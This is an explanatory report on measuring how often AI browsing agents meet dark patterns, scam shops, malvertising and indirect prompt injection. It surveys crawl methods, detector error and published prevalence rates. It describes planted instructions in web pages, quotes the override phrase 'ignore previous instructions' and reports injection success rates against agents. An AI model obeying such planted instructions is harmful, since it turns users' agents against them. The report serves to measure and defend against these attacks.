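# How often AI browsing agents meet manipulative content on the real web

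## What is being estimated, and why do small rates matter?

AI browsing agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to operate a web browser on a person's behalf. The user writes a request, such as to find and order a particular television, and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. These agents encounter the same pushy checkout pages, dishonest advertisements and fake shops that people do, and they also read text that some site owners and attackers write specifically for machines.

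Banks and journalists have begun to warn about the risks of AI shopping agents. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a warning from six major banks about fraud, privacy and payments. In November 2026, CBS News, in *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, described AI bots accidentally steering shoppers to online shops that scammers had built with AI. Such warnings establish that a problem can happen, but judging whether it is a rare nuisance or a large cost requires a rate. That rate has several parts that are easy to confuse.

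### One purchase, from search to checkout

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how websites can recognise browsing agents, describes their basic mechanism as a loop. Software gives the language model the current state of the browser as the page's underlying code, a screenshot, or both. The model outputs a command, such as clicking a button or typing a word. The software executes it, the page changes, and the loop starts again. Each command is one action. In the study's shopping task, on a test site that the researchers built, agents had to search, filter, choose an item and put it in a cart. All seven agents in the study completed the task, typically within three minutes.

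Real shopping often starts earlier, at a search engine, and manipulation can start there too. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from 2026 in which a Google search for a "rolling tv on wheels" returned a sponsored listing in the top slot at A$124.25. The landing page offered the same television at the same price, then redirected after about a second to a shop on another domain that used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. This shop had lowered the price to $86.53 and displayed fake scarcity counters and trust seals that no organisation had issued. ALDI's Australian stores sell no such television. Wu and colleagues note that an agent shopping for a user would see the same pages.

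The listing at the top is an instance of *malvertising*, advertising that delivers malware, forced redirects, phishing or scams through ordinary ad networks. Because the network fills the ad slot, these ads can appear on the pages of respectable search engines and newspapers. An agent can meet one before it has chosen a shop.

The ad leads to a *phishing or scam site*. Phishing means impersonating a trusted party to obtain passwords, card details or other secrets. The operator of a scam site may not impersonate anyone, and may just take money for goods that never arrive or charge a fee that unlocks nothing. The fake ALDI shop combines the two by using a stolen brand to make a sale.

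Suppose instead that the agent scrolls past the ad and picks a genuine retailer. On the product page and in the cart, it may still meet *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that steer, pressure or deceive visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a countdown that restarts on every visit or a warranty the site has already added. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) sorts the resulting damage into privacy leaks, unwanted notifications or engagement, and unexpected spending.

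*Indirect prompt injection* is text placed in content that an AI system will read, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. For example, a product review might contain an order for AI assistants to open a certain link. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trace the weakness to how developers build these systems. The model receives the developer's instructions and the page's text as one stream of natural language, and nothing reliably marks the boundary between them. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible carrier.

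### From a bad page to a harmed user

The fake ALDI shop slightly raises the *prevalence* of scam sites. Prevalence is the share of sites, pages or ad impressions that carry a hazard, regardless of who is browsing. The *exposure rate* is how often an agent meets a hazard, per page, per action or per task, so it also depends on where the agent goes. The two measures can differ widely. Ten thousand fake shops that no search engine lists raise prevalence but expose almost nobody, while a single fake shop with the top ad slot for a popular search reaches many buyers.

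*Susceptibility* is the probability that an agent that meets a hazard does what the hazard is meant to make it do. An agent that loads the fake shop and then goes back to the search results has been exposed but has not failed. If it pays, that is a harmful failure. The *harm* is what the user loses as a result, here $86.53 plus any damage a thief does with the card number and home address.

A short identity ties these together:

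**expected harmful failures = number of opportunities × exposure rate × susceptibility**

An opportunity is one unit of browsing, and it must be the same unit that the exposure rate uses. For example, if a hypothetical service's agents load 10 million pages a day and one page in 100,000 carries a phishing form, the agents meet 100 such forms a day. If they fill in 5% of them, five users a day lose their details. The *per-action failure rate* is those five failures divided by all the actions the agents took, including harmless ones. At two actions per page, that is one in four million.

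The identity holds even when encounters are not independent, because expected values still add. But the susceptibility figure must match the hazards agents actually meet. If a browser's filter removes the crude phishing pages and misses the convincing ones, exposure falls but susceptibility to the remaining pages rises, so a figure measured on the old mixture will understate the failures. Different kinds of hazard also need separate terms in the sum. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents went through with 28% of the scams that involved a payment and only 2% of those that involved credentials, card details or access to a wallet.

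Severity needs to be weighed separately, because a count of failures treats an unwanted newsletter the same as an emptied bank account. Suppose that in a million shopping tasks, agents leave a pre-ticked newsletter box ticked 50,000 times and pay $150 to a fake shop 20 times. That makes 50,020 failures. The user can fix nearly all of them by clicking an unsubscribe link, and the 20 payments, which lose users $3,000, barely change the total. Multiplying the number of failures of each type by their average loss and adding the results gives an expected loss, which is closer to what a user or an insurer would want to know, though it is hard to put a dollar value on a leaked home address.

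### The same event in five units

The estimated rate depends heavily on the denominator. In an invented log, an agent carries out 1,000 shopping tasks. In each task it visits 4 sites, loads 20 pages, receives 100 ads and takes 40 actions. Two of the ads in the log are malicious, and they appear in different tasks.

| Unit | Total in the log | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ad impression (one display of one ad) | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
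| Action | 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Page load | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Site visit | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Task | 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

All five rates are correct, and the highest is a hundred times the lowest. An advertising company would naturally quote the first row. The last row is probably the most useful to a customer deciding whether to let an agent do their shopping. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the agent browses and how hazards cluster. If both ads had appeared in the same task, for example, the rate per page would not change, but the share of tasks affected would halve.

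Prevalence figures usually count each distinct site or page once, whether it has ten visitors or ten million. They also depend on how deep the researchers look. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) presents a tool that detects privacy-related dark patterns and tests it on 485 selected websites. The tool found at least one such pattern on 34.43% of the sites when it checked only homepages, and on 98.14% when it explored the same sites further. An agent on its way to a checkout goes well past the homepage, so the higher rate is closer to its situation, although the agent may not encounter a pattern that appears elsewhere on the site.

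Khodayari and colleagues count planted instructions by page and by host (roughly, by website). In a public web archive, they confirmed cases on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, about 8 per million, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, about 11 per million. The two rates are close here, but they measure different things. A site operator can put an instruction on thousands of pages with one change. For example, a single template, an order to tell a story, accounted for 1,463 pages on just two hosts. The host count is more informative in such cases. The page count is more informative for a job board or marketplace, where many unconnected people may each plant their own text on one host.

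Failure rates also depend on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempted injections in each. With extended thinking on and additional safeguards off, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. With the company's strongest safeguards on, both figures were zero.

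### One in a million, every day

Suppose an agent meets a certain hazard in one of every 50,000 tasks and is manipulated by it 5% of the time. It then fails harmfully once in a million tasks on average. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 99.9% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then run a million tasks a day with the same agent, the expected number is one failure a day. At 30 million tasks a day, it is 30 failures a day, or about 11,000 a year.

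*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap for language models in general. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of each query's chance of going well. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, that comes to 63%. Jones and colleagues also note that the risk often comes from a small number of queries with a high probability of failure. For a browsing agent, the equivalent would be a few pages on which it fails nearly every time, even though its average failure rate looks negligible.

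### Why benchmarks cannot supply the answer alone

An encounter that happens once in 50,000 tasks is too rare to wait for, so researchers put the hazard in front of the agent themselves. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built this way yields a lot of information per run about how susceptible agents are. Cuvin and colleagues assembled 700 web tasks with dark patterns and found that the patterns steered leading agents to the bad outcome in over 70% of them, compared with an average of 31% for people. This doesn't mean that 70% of purchases will go wrong, because every task in the benchmark contained a dark pattern.

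Other tests also fix the exposure rate. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) has 88 scenarios, each with one active dark pattern. *SusBench* (2025) excludes from its analysis the few runs in which the agent or human participant did not encounter or interact with the pattern, in one case because a coffee shop was closed when agents ran at night. Wu and colleagues start each test with the agent already on the website and leave out how it got there. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the model always views the attack. These choices are sensible for measuring susceptibility, but they set the exposure rate to 100% by design.

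Treating such a score as a real-world rate gives absurd results. The weakest performer in *ScamWorld*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, completed the harmful final step on 35% of the scam sites. It averaged 3.5 actions per task, so it had about one harmful failure for every ten actions, but that rate is for a web made up of scams.

Anthropic calculated the attack success rate for its browser extension as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, and wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". The risk also depends on how often an agent encounters attacks, which this rate doesn't measure. At 1%, an agent that encounters one attack a year fails about once a century, while one that encounters an attack every day fails about every hundred days.

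Exposure can also affect a benchmark score unnoticed. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* describes agents that failed at an earlier step, such as the checkout process, and so never reached the dark pattern that came after it, such as an unwanted warranty. A more capable agent would get that far, so progress on ordinary tasks can raise exposure while better training lowers susceptibility. Separating the two effects requires evidence on exposure from outside the benchmark, from crawls of real sites and logs of live traffic.

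## How does a web crawl produce a prevalence rate?

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and records what the servers send back. To measure prevalence, researchers pick a list of sites or an archive of pages, load the pages, search them for signs of the hazard and check the hits by hand. The prevalence rate is the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of pages or sites examined.

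### Choosing the sites

Most studies begin with a popularity ranking. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) reviewed 107 web-measurement papers and found that 61 used Tranco, a ranking of popular domains made for researchers, while 7 used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) showed that outsiders could easily manipulate the older rankings. A single web request could change a domain's rank on the widely used Alexa list, so an attacker could get malicious sites into a study or onto a whitelist.

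Crawling a whole list is often impractical, so many teams take only the top few thousand domains. Zhang and colleagues compared such samples with full scans for common security flaws. Rates in samples of the top 10,000 domains differed from the rate for the full list of 500,000 by up to 10.6 percentage points, while rates in random samples from the same list came close. But even random samples from Tranco, a list of popular domains, gave rates up to 19.6 points away from the rate in Common Crawl. Popular domains differ from the wider web, which explains the gap, and neither exactly matches the mix of sites an agent visits.

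Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a random pilot of 1–2% of the list and enlarging it until the estimate stabilizes. This works for common flaws, but if only 8 pages in a million contain a hazard, a random sample of 10,000 pages has a 92% chance of including none of them.

### Archives, scripted browsers and live logs

The easiest way to examine a very large number of pages is to read copies that someone else has already collected. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of that archive in four weeks, using 50 parallel workers. An archived copy holds what the server sent to one crawler on one day, which is enough to find instructions planted in a page's source code but not a fee that appears at the last step of a checkout.

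To measure dark patterns on shopping sites, a crawler has to act like a shopper. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) started with 361,102 popular sites, used a commercial classifier to identify the shops, and kept the 19,455 in English. One script searched each shop for product pages. A second chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and clicked through to the checkout, saving page text and screenshots along the way. In a test on 100 product pages, the second script reached the checkout 66 times. In another 14 cases it added the product to the cart but did not reach the checkout, often because the product needed complicated choices, such as the dimensions of a rug.

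These failures affect the denominator. The first script found product pages on 11,286 of the 19,455 shops, and Mathur and colleagues used the smaller number to calculate that 11.1% of shops had dark patterns. Dividing by the full total would have given 6.4%. The smaller denominator is the better choice, since nobody inspected the other shops, but applying the rate to shops in general assumes that the uninspected ones are similar.

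Live telemetry logs what loads during real visits. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, gave 26 people a browser extension that recorded 4,353 page visits, then compared the logs with what crawlers recorded on the same pages. Conventional crawlers picked up 58–68% of the advertising and tracking companies that people encountered. Crawlers steered by a language model picked up 82–87%, but about half of what they recorded did not appear in the human visits.

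A live log counts a popular page every time someone opens it, so it measures exposure more directly than a crawl does. But calculating a rate from it requires a record of all visits, including the harmless ones. Khodayari and colleagues note that a Palo Alto Networks report on planted instructions, based on the security company's own telemetry, describes cases but doesn't estimate prevalence.

### From a match to a confirmed case

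Khodayari and colleagues searched their half of the archive for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and got 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem in its own scan of Common Crawl, where most of the simple matches were harmless educational material. Its researchers used the Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the document, and people then reviewed the results.

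Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches that shared the same text and position, and two reviewers manually decided whether each group was a real instruction to a machine or just a discussion of one. Removing the discussions left 12,075 matches on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, down from 20,350 pages and 999 hosts. Without the review, the rate would have been about twice as high by page and 3.5 times as high by host.

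Dark patterns require more judgement to identify. Mathur and colleagues' crawl produced about 13 million snippets of text. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million, which software grouped into 10,277 clusters. One researcher picked out 1,768 clusters for closer review. Two researchers then coded 200 of these and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they resolved their disagreements, one of them coded the rest.

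This checking is necessary because even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose 8 pages per million carry a hazard and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages. In a million pages, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and find at most 8 real hazards. The phrase list used by Khodayari and colleagues raised only about 9 false alarms per million pages, but these still made up more than half of the pages it flagged.

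### Correcting for detector error

When there are too many flags to check by hand, researchers can label a sample of pages, measure how often the detector errs, and correct the overall rate. They need two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of hazardous pages that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean pages that it leaves alone. The apparent rate, meaning the share of all pages flagged, mixes true finds with false alarms:

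**apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The correction can be large. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had an AI agent inspect the procedures Californians use to request their personal data from data brokers. On sites that people had already labelled, the agent caught only 40.5% of the cases of "hidden information", and the paper's accuracy figures imply a specificity of about 94%. The agent flagged hidden information on 21.1% of the remaining sites, which the formula raises to about 44%. But the sensitivity estimate comes from only about 40 positive sites,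 and that uncertainty alone would allow a corrected rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%.

A scanner's false positives and missed cases sometimes nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan of 31,132 skills (add-on instruction packages for AI agents) flagged 26.1% as vulnerable. In a validation set of 200, about 13% of the flags were wrong, and the scanner missed about 17% of the vulnerable skills. After allowing for uncertainty, the study puts the rate at 23–30%.

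The formula also assumes that error rates from the labelled sample hold on other pages. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, they apparently don't. Its detector wrongly flagged 43 of 233 clean test pages, or 18%, and caught about 94% of the pages with privacy dark patterns. In the wild, it flagged 34.43% of homepages. If the same error rates applied there, only about 21% of homepages would contain these patterns, and only 58% of the flags would be correct. Yet the researchers checked 17 of the flagged sites by hand and found dark patterns on 16. Either the detector makes fewer false alarms on homepages than on the test pages, or the hand check was more lenient than the original labelling.

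False alarms matter more for the finding that 98.14% of sites were flagged after deeper exploration. The tool checked about 11 pages per site and counted the site if it flagged any of them. If each clean page had an independent 18% chance of a false alarm, about 89% of completely clean sites would be counted. False alarms probably repeat within a site, which would lower that number, but the hand check covered only sites flagged on their homepages, so it can't show whether they do.

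For very rare hazards, the correction is useless. In the example with 8 hazardous pages per million, a perfectly sensitive detector flags about 1,008 pages per million. If the researchers estimate its false-alarm rate at 0.09% instead of the true 0.1%, the formula returns 108 hazardous pages per million. If they estimate 0.11%, it returns minus 92. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 4 per million would take about 250 million labelled clean pages. Checking every flag, as Khodayari and colleagues did, is much easier, but it leaves the misses uncounted.

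No formula can recover a true rate from a detector that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns and raised no flags in one batch. If a detector flags hazardous pages hardly more often than clean ones, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

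### Many pages on few hosts, and small checks

A large page count can make a rate look more certain than it is. If the 9,676 confirmed pages in the prompt-injection study were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7.9 to 8.2 per million. But many come from the same few operators. Five of the study's templates account for nearly 3,400 pages on what appear to be six hosts. If hosts are the independent units, the clustering of pages on those six alone widens the interval to at least 5.8 to 10.4 per million.

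One remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole hosts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of the results reflects how much the rate depends on a few large hosts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to comments on scientific papers, resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each round also draws new values for the detector's sensitivity and specificity, so the interval includes the uncertainty in both.

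Checking only a small sample of flagged sites leaves the detector's precision uncertain. Dark patterns were found on 16 of 17 checked sites, which gives an estimated precision of 94%, with a 95% interval from 71% to almost 100%. Of the 167 sites flagged on their homepages, anywhere from about 119 to nearly all could therefore have dark patterns. Checking around 90 sites would have narrowed the interval to about 5 points either way. But all 17 sites came from the flagged group, and checking more of that group would still not show how many sites with dark patterns the detector missed. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) shows that the variance of a corrected rate has separate parts for sensitivity, specificity and the main sample, so labelling more pages sometimes reduces uncertainty more than crawling more.

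### What pushes a rate down

Detectors miss variants they were not built to find. The phrase list in the prompt-injection study was not designed to catch instructions in other languages, unusual wordings or images. Mathur and colleagues analysed only text, so they missed tricks that depend on colour or layout. Both teams describe their rates as lower bounds.

Crawls also miss some content. Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Other sites use cloaking, showing crawlers a harmless page and showing the harmful content only to selected visitors. Cloaking is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes to a page. When Khodayari and colleagues returned after about three months to pages that had contained instructions in their HTML elements, roughly a third of the instructions were gone. The owners might have removed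 them, or the sites might have hidden them from the automated browser, so the team reloaded the pages in a normal browser window and checked by hand.

Some sites refuse automated visitors. Sakib and colleagues found that refusals were similar for all their crawlers on landing pages but rose on later pages for browsers running standard automation software. A team that tests for blocking only on landing pages will therefore underestimate how much it loses on later pages. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) lists blocking among the things a crawl study should report.

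Shallow crawling also misses hazards, but loading more pages doesn't always find more of them. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* compared two methods on 40 sites with 129 known cases, counting each type of pattern once per site. A crawler that followed links systematically found 86 of the cases after loading 4,395 pages, while an agent that carried out realistic tasks found 104 after loading 418.

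Leaving failed visits out of the denominator can raise or lower a prevalence rate. Sun and colleagues' agent completed 79% of the request procedures in its large-scale run and found unnecessary barriers in 48.6% of those. Even if all of those findings were correct, the rate for all sites could be between 38% and 59%, depending on what the failed visits would have shown.

### What pushes a rate up

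A broad definition of manipulative content raises the prevalence rate. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks abroad, which found "at least one possible dark pattern" on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. Under that definition, a site counts even if its only "possible" dark pattern is a borderline design that a stricter coder would reject.

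Starting from suspicious sites has a similar effect. To build part of their benchmark, Cuvin and colleagues took sites already known to contain dark patterns, followed links up to three levels deep, used a classifier to keep the pages most likely to contain more, and then checked those pages by hand. This is an efficient way to collect test cases, but the share of such pages with dark patterns is almost useless for estimating how common they are on the rest of the web.

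## How common are dark patterns on the sites agents use?

Published rates for dark patterns range from about 11% of shopping sites to 98% of popular websites of all kinds. Most of the gap comes from what researchers counted as a dark pattern and how deeply they explored each site. Neither number measures how often a pattern would cause a user to lose money or give up personal data.

### Sales pressure and hidden charges in shops

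The low figure, 11.1%, comes from the 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues. They examined 53,180 product pages, at most five per shop, and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of 11,286 shops.

Most of these were sales pressure, with messages about scarcity, deadlines and other customers making up 82% of all cases. Low-stock messages appeared on 581 shops, countdown timers on 361, and notices about what other shoppers were doing on 264. "Sneaking" was far rarer, appearing on 23 shops, or about one in 490. This category covers adding a product to the cart unasked, revealing a charge just before payment, and presenting a recurring fee as a one-time one. One florist's site added a $3.99 greeting card to the order of a shopper who had declined cards, and another disclosed a $2.99 "care and handling" charge only at the last step.

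To find false countdown timers, the researchers sent their crawler back every four hours for five days and checked what happened when the time ran out. In 157 of 393 cases, the clock restarted or the offer stayed valid. They also read the code behind notices about other shoppers and found sites that made up the number of current viewers with a random number generator. The team could show that 183 shops (1.6%) displayed deceptive messages. The real number is probably higher, because the team could not check notices generated by a shop's server.

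Popular shops were more likely to use dark patterns. The rank correlation was −0.62, which is negative because the most popular site has the lowest rank number. If agents mostly visit well-known shops, they will meet these patterns more often than the 11.1% average.

The text-only analysis found only 25 cases of visual trickery, which the team noticed only because of nearby wording. The crawler also skipped homepages, search results and account creation, and it never completed a purchase, so it missed anything shops do afterward.

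Consumer authorities have reported higher rates. The European Commission (2023) and national authorities checked 399 online shops for three practices: fake countdown timers, interfaces designed to lead people to purchases or subscriptions, and hidden information. They found at least one on 148 shops (37%). According to Monaco Life's news report *Dark patterns*, 70 cases involved hidden information that could affect the price. A later sweep, described in the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), found that 18% of traders used pressure selling, and more than half of those cases were misleading. It also found that 10% used drip pricing, which means adding fees such as shipping or service charges late in the purchase.

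That 10% is more than 200 times the rate of hidden costs in the 2019 crawl, which found them on five shops. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Shops often reveal extra charges only after the customer has entered an address and billing details, but the crawler stopped at the checkout page. The Commission also counts late shipping fees, whereas Mathur and colleagues looked for unexpected extras such as handling fees. An agent that completes purchases would encounter both kinds of charge, so 10% is the better guide for such agents, although a late shipping fee often covers a real cost.

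### Subscriptions, accounts and privacy choices

Reviews that focus on subscriptions and personal data find much higher rates. Two international networks of regulators ran coordinated sweeps between January 29 and February 2, 2024. The consumer-protection network examined 642 websites and apps that offered subscriptions. It found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of them and more than one on nearly 67%, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The choice of sites matters because a company that sells subscriptions has more opportunities to hide renewals and obstruct cancellations than a shop that sells one-time purchases.

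The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) reports an even higher rate. Privacy regulators examined 899 websites and 111 apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them. But 89% of the privacy policies they reviewed counted as a dark pattern simply because they were longer than 3,000 words or used technical and confusing language. A long policy is much less of an obstacle for a language model than for a person.

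The sweep's narrower results are more useful for judging what an agent will face. When sites and apps asked for a privacy choice, 48% preselected the less private option and 57% made that option more prominent. In 55% of cases, investigators could not find a way to delete an account. 9% of the sites and apps required more personal information to close an account than to open one, which complicates the task for an agent told to cancel something and share as little as possible.

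The 98% figure comes from *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, but its tool, DPAgent, flagged 34% of the same sites when it checked only their homepages. DPAgent captured 5,206 pages from the 485 sites, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model then compared the screenshots with written descriptions of seven privacy-related patterns.

The researchers took the 50 most visited sites in each of 14 categories, then removed regional duplicates and sites that did not respond properly. The sample therefore consists of well-known sites. The researchers also excluded search engines and email services as containing little information, though agents are likely to use both constantly.

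The definitions of dark patterns are very broad. A sign-up page counts if it says that continuing means agreeing to a linked policy. An ad that blends into the page counts as disguised even if it is labeled "Ad" or "Sponsored". Requiring people to sign in can also count. Under these rules, it would be hard to find a large commercial website without a dark pattern.

For that reason, the detector's false alarms and the small hand check may matter less here than they first appear to. Using the same definitions, five experts labelled 418 screenshots from 40 test sites and found patterns on 185 of the screenshots, or 44%. The 129 known cases on those sites average more than three types of pattern per site. A true rate close to 98% is therefore plausible if an ordinary link to a privacy policy can count as a dark pattern.

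The homepage figure is less reliable. In a separate comparison of the top 50 sites in each of four regions, the tool flagged 156 of 200 homepages, with regional rates from 70% to 84%. If those 200 sites came from the same 485, only 11 of the remaining 285 homepages would have been flagged, which is possible but odd.

Sun and colleagues largely avoided the problem of choosing sites by studying all 456 sites they could reach from California's register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. They also used a stricter definition, and counted a design as a dark pattern only if it violated a consumer's reasonable expectations and the annotators could identify how it hindered a request for personal data.

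People labelled 100 of the sites and an AI agent audited the other 356. The agent found unnecessary barriers, such as demands for government ID or requirements to download an app, in 48.6% of completed procedures. It found each of seven other patterns in 15% to 35%. On the labelled sites, the agent's false alarms for barriers nearly equalled its misses, so "about half" is a reasonable estimate for that pattern. People also found the categories hard to apply. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) between two annotators working independently was 0.52 on the first 20 sites and rose to 0.74 on the next 20, after they had discussed their disagreements.

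### Advertisements that look like news

An agent that researches a product before buying it may end up reading an advertorial, an ad written to look like a news article. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how often news sites carry ads that lead to advertorials. They crawled 450 news sites five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the US, between October 2024 and February 2025. On each visit, they loaded the homepage and five random inner pages and collected the ads.

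At each location, 35–37% of the sites displayed at least one ad for a "problematic" advertorial. A page counted as one if it had the typical structure or disclaimers of an advertorial and if a classifier trained on data from security and reputation services rated its domain as suspicious. The Guardian, Euronews and CNN were among the sites that carried these ads.

In a hand check of 731 landing pages, everything the detector flagged was an advertorial, but it missed 40% of the advertorials in the sample. The share of sites with flagged advertorials is still much higher than the share of ads, because a site counted if even one ad across five crawls led to one. Of the 186,124 ad links the team collected, just over 10,000, or about 5%, led to a flagged advertorial.

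Many of these pages disclose that they are advertising, but the median disclaimer sits 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of disclaimers have less contrast with their background than accessibility guidelines require. An agent that reads the page's code can read pale grey text as easily as black, while one that works from screenshots may never scroll down to the disclaimer. Health products were the most common subject, at 44.5% of advertorials, and some of the worst-rated sites collected names, addresses and phone numbers through their order forms.

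### Why the rates run from 11% to 98%

| Source | Unit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | Shop | Any of 15 types, found through text | 11.1% |
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | Shop | Provably deceptive message | 1.6% |
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | Shop | Sneaking | 0.2% |
| European Commission, 2023 | Shop | Any of three practices | 37% |
| FTC, 2024 | Subscription site or app | Any possible dark pattern | 76% |
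| Global Privacy Enforcement Network, 2024 | Site or app | Any privacy pattern, including long policies | 97% |
| European Commission, 2026 | Trader | Pressure selling | 18% |
| European Commission, 2026 | Trader | Drip pricing | 10% |
| *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, 2026 | Homepage | Any of seven privacy patterns | 34% |
| *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, 2026 | Explored site | Any of seven privacy patterns | 98% |
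| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Completed data-request procedure | Unnecessary barriers | 49% |
| Papadogiannakis and colleagues, 2026 | News site, over five crawls | Ad for a problematic advertorial | 35–37% |

Differences in how studies define dark patterns probably explain more of the spread in their estimates than any other factor. On the same 11,286 shops, the rate drops from 11.1% to 1.6% if only provably false messages count, and to 0.2% if only sneaking does. A broader definition that includes long privacy policies, or links to them, will cover nearly every large company.

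A longer checklist can also raise the headline rate, because most headline rates count sites with at least one pattern. If the eight patterns in the data-broker audit occurred independently at the rates the agent reported, about 91% of procedures would contain at least one, even though the most common pattern appears in only about half. That figure would be accurate but would give a poor idea of what a typical request involves.

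The best evidence on the effect of browsing deeper into a site is the rise from 34% to 98% on the same sites with the same detector, though false alarms may explain part of it. Companies ask for data on sign-up forms and settings pages, which a visitor who leaves after the homepage doesn't see.

The studies also chose different kinds of sites, which adds to the difference in their rates. The 2019 crawl reached many small shops, while DPAgent visited only the leading sites in their categories. In the privacy sweep, each authority chose its own focus, often an industry it already prioritized. Detection methods differed too. Investigators and models with screenshots can notice visual tricks that a text crawl misses.

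We can't tell how much of the difference is due to the year, because none of these studies repeats an earlier one with the same method. For example, the Commission's 37% and 18% don't show a decline, because the first covers three practices and the second covers one. There are reasons to expect change in either direction. Outside companies supply many of the notices about other shoppers, and in 2019 the most common supplier was present on 406 of the crawled shops. The e-commerce platform Shopify temporarily removed that supplier's plug-in because it enabled fake notices, a single decision that could affect hundreds of shops. The law may also change. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a planned EU Digital Fairness Act that would target dark patterns, drip pricing and subscription traps.

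### Matching a rate to a task

Some dark patterns, such as countdown timers, affect a purchase only if they influence the agent's choice. Others take effect by default, such as a pre-ticked insurance box that costs money unless the agent notices and unticks it. Some designs leave no good option, such as a form that won't proceed without a phone number.

Few of the shops in the 11.1% use patterns that directly threaten a shopper's money or data. Adding up the shops with sneaking, pushy upselling, trick questions, forced enrolment or subscriptions that are hard to cancel gives at most 131, or 1.2% of those crawled. This count is surely too low, because a text crawler is much more likely to miss a fee added late in checkout or an unlabelled checkbox than a banner saying only three items remain.

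If each shop has an independent 11.1% chance of using a dark pattern, an agent that compares four shops and buys from one will meet at least one dark pattern in about 38% of its tasks, usually a timer or a stock warning. Hidden charges tend to appear in the cart or at checkout, and the agent checks out at only one shop, so the single-shop rate applies to them. That rate is somewhere between the crawl's 1.2% and the Commission's 10% for drip pricing.

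An agent that signs its user up for a streaming service or a gym faces a rate closer to the 76% from the subscription sweep. For an agent that sets cookie preferences, the relevant figure is the 48% of sites and apps that preselect the less private option, so leaving the defaults alone would give away data about half the time. An agent that sends requests to data brokers should expect an unnecessary barrier in about half of cases. For an agent that reads the news, the 5% of ad links is more informative than the 35–37% of sites, provided that the agent follows ads.

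The 97% and 98% figures support only the very general conclusion that an agent browsing widely will meet something a regulator or researcher would call a dark pattern, probably within its first few sites.

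## How often does a page show a malicious advertisement?

On large, established websites, roughly one ad in 300 was malicious in 2025, according to Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026). At that rate, about 1.6% of pages with five ads would show at least one malicious ad. Confiant sells protection against such ads, and little independent evidence is available to check its figure. Rates in social media feeds appear to be several times higher.

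### How a reputable site ends up with a bad ad

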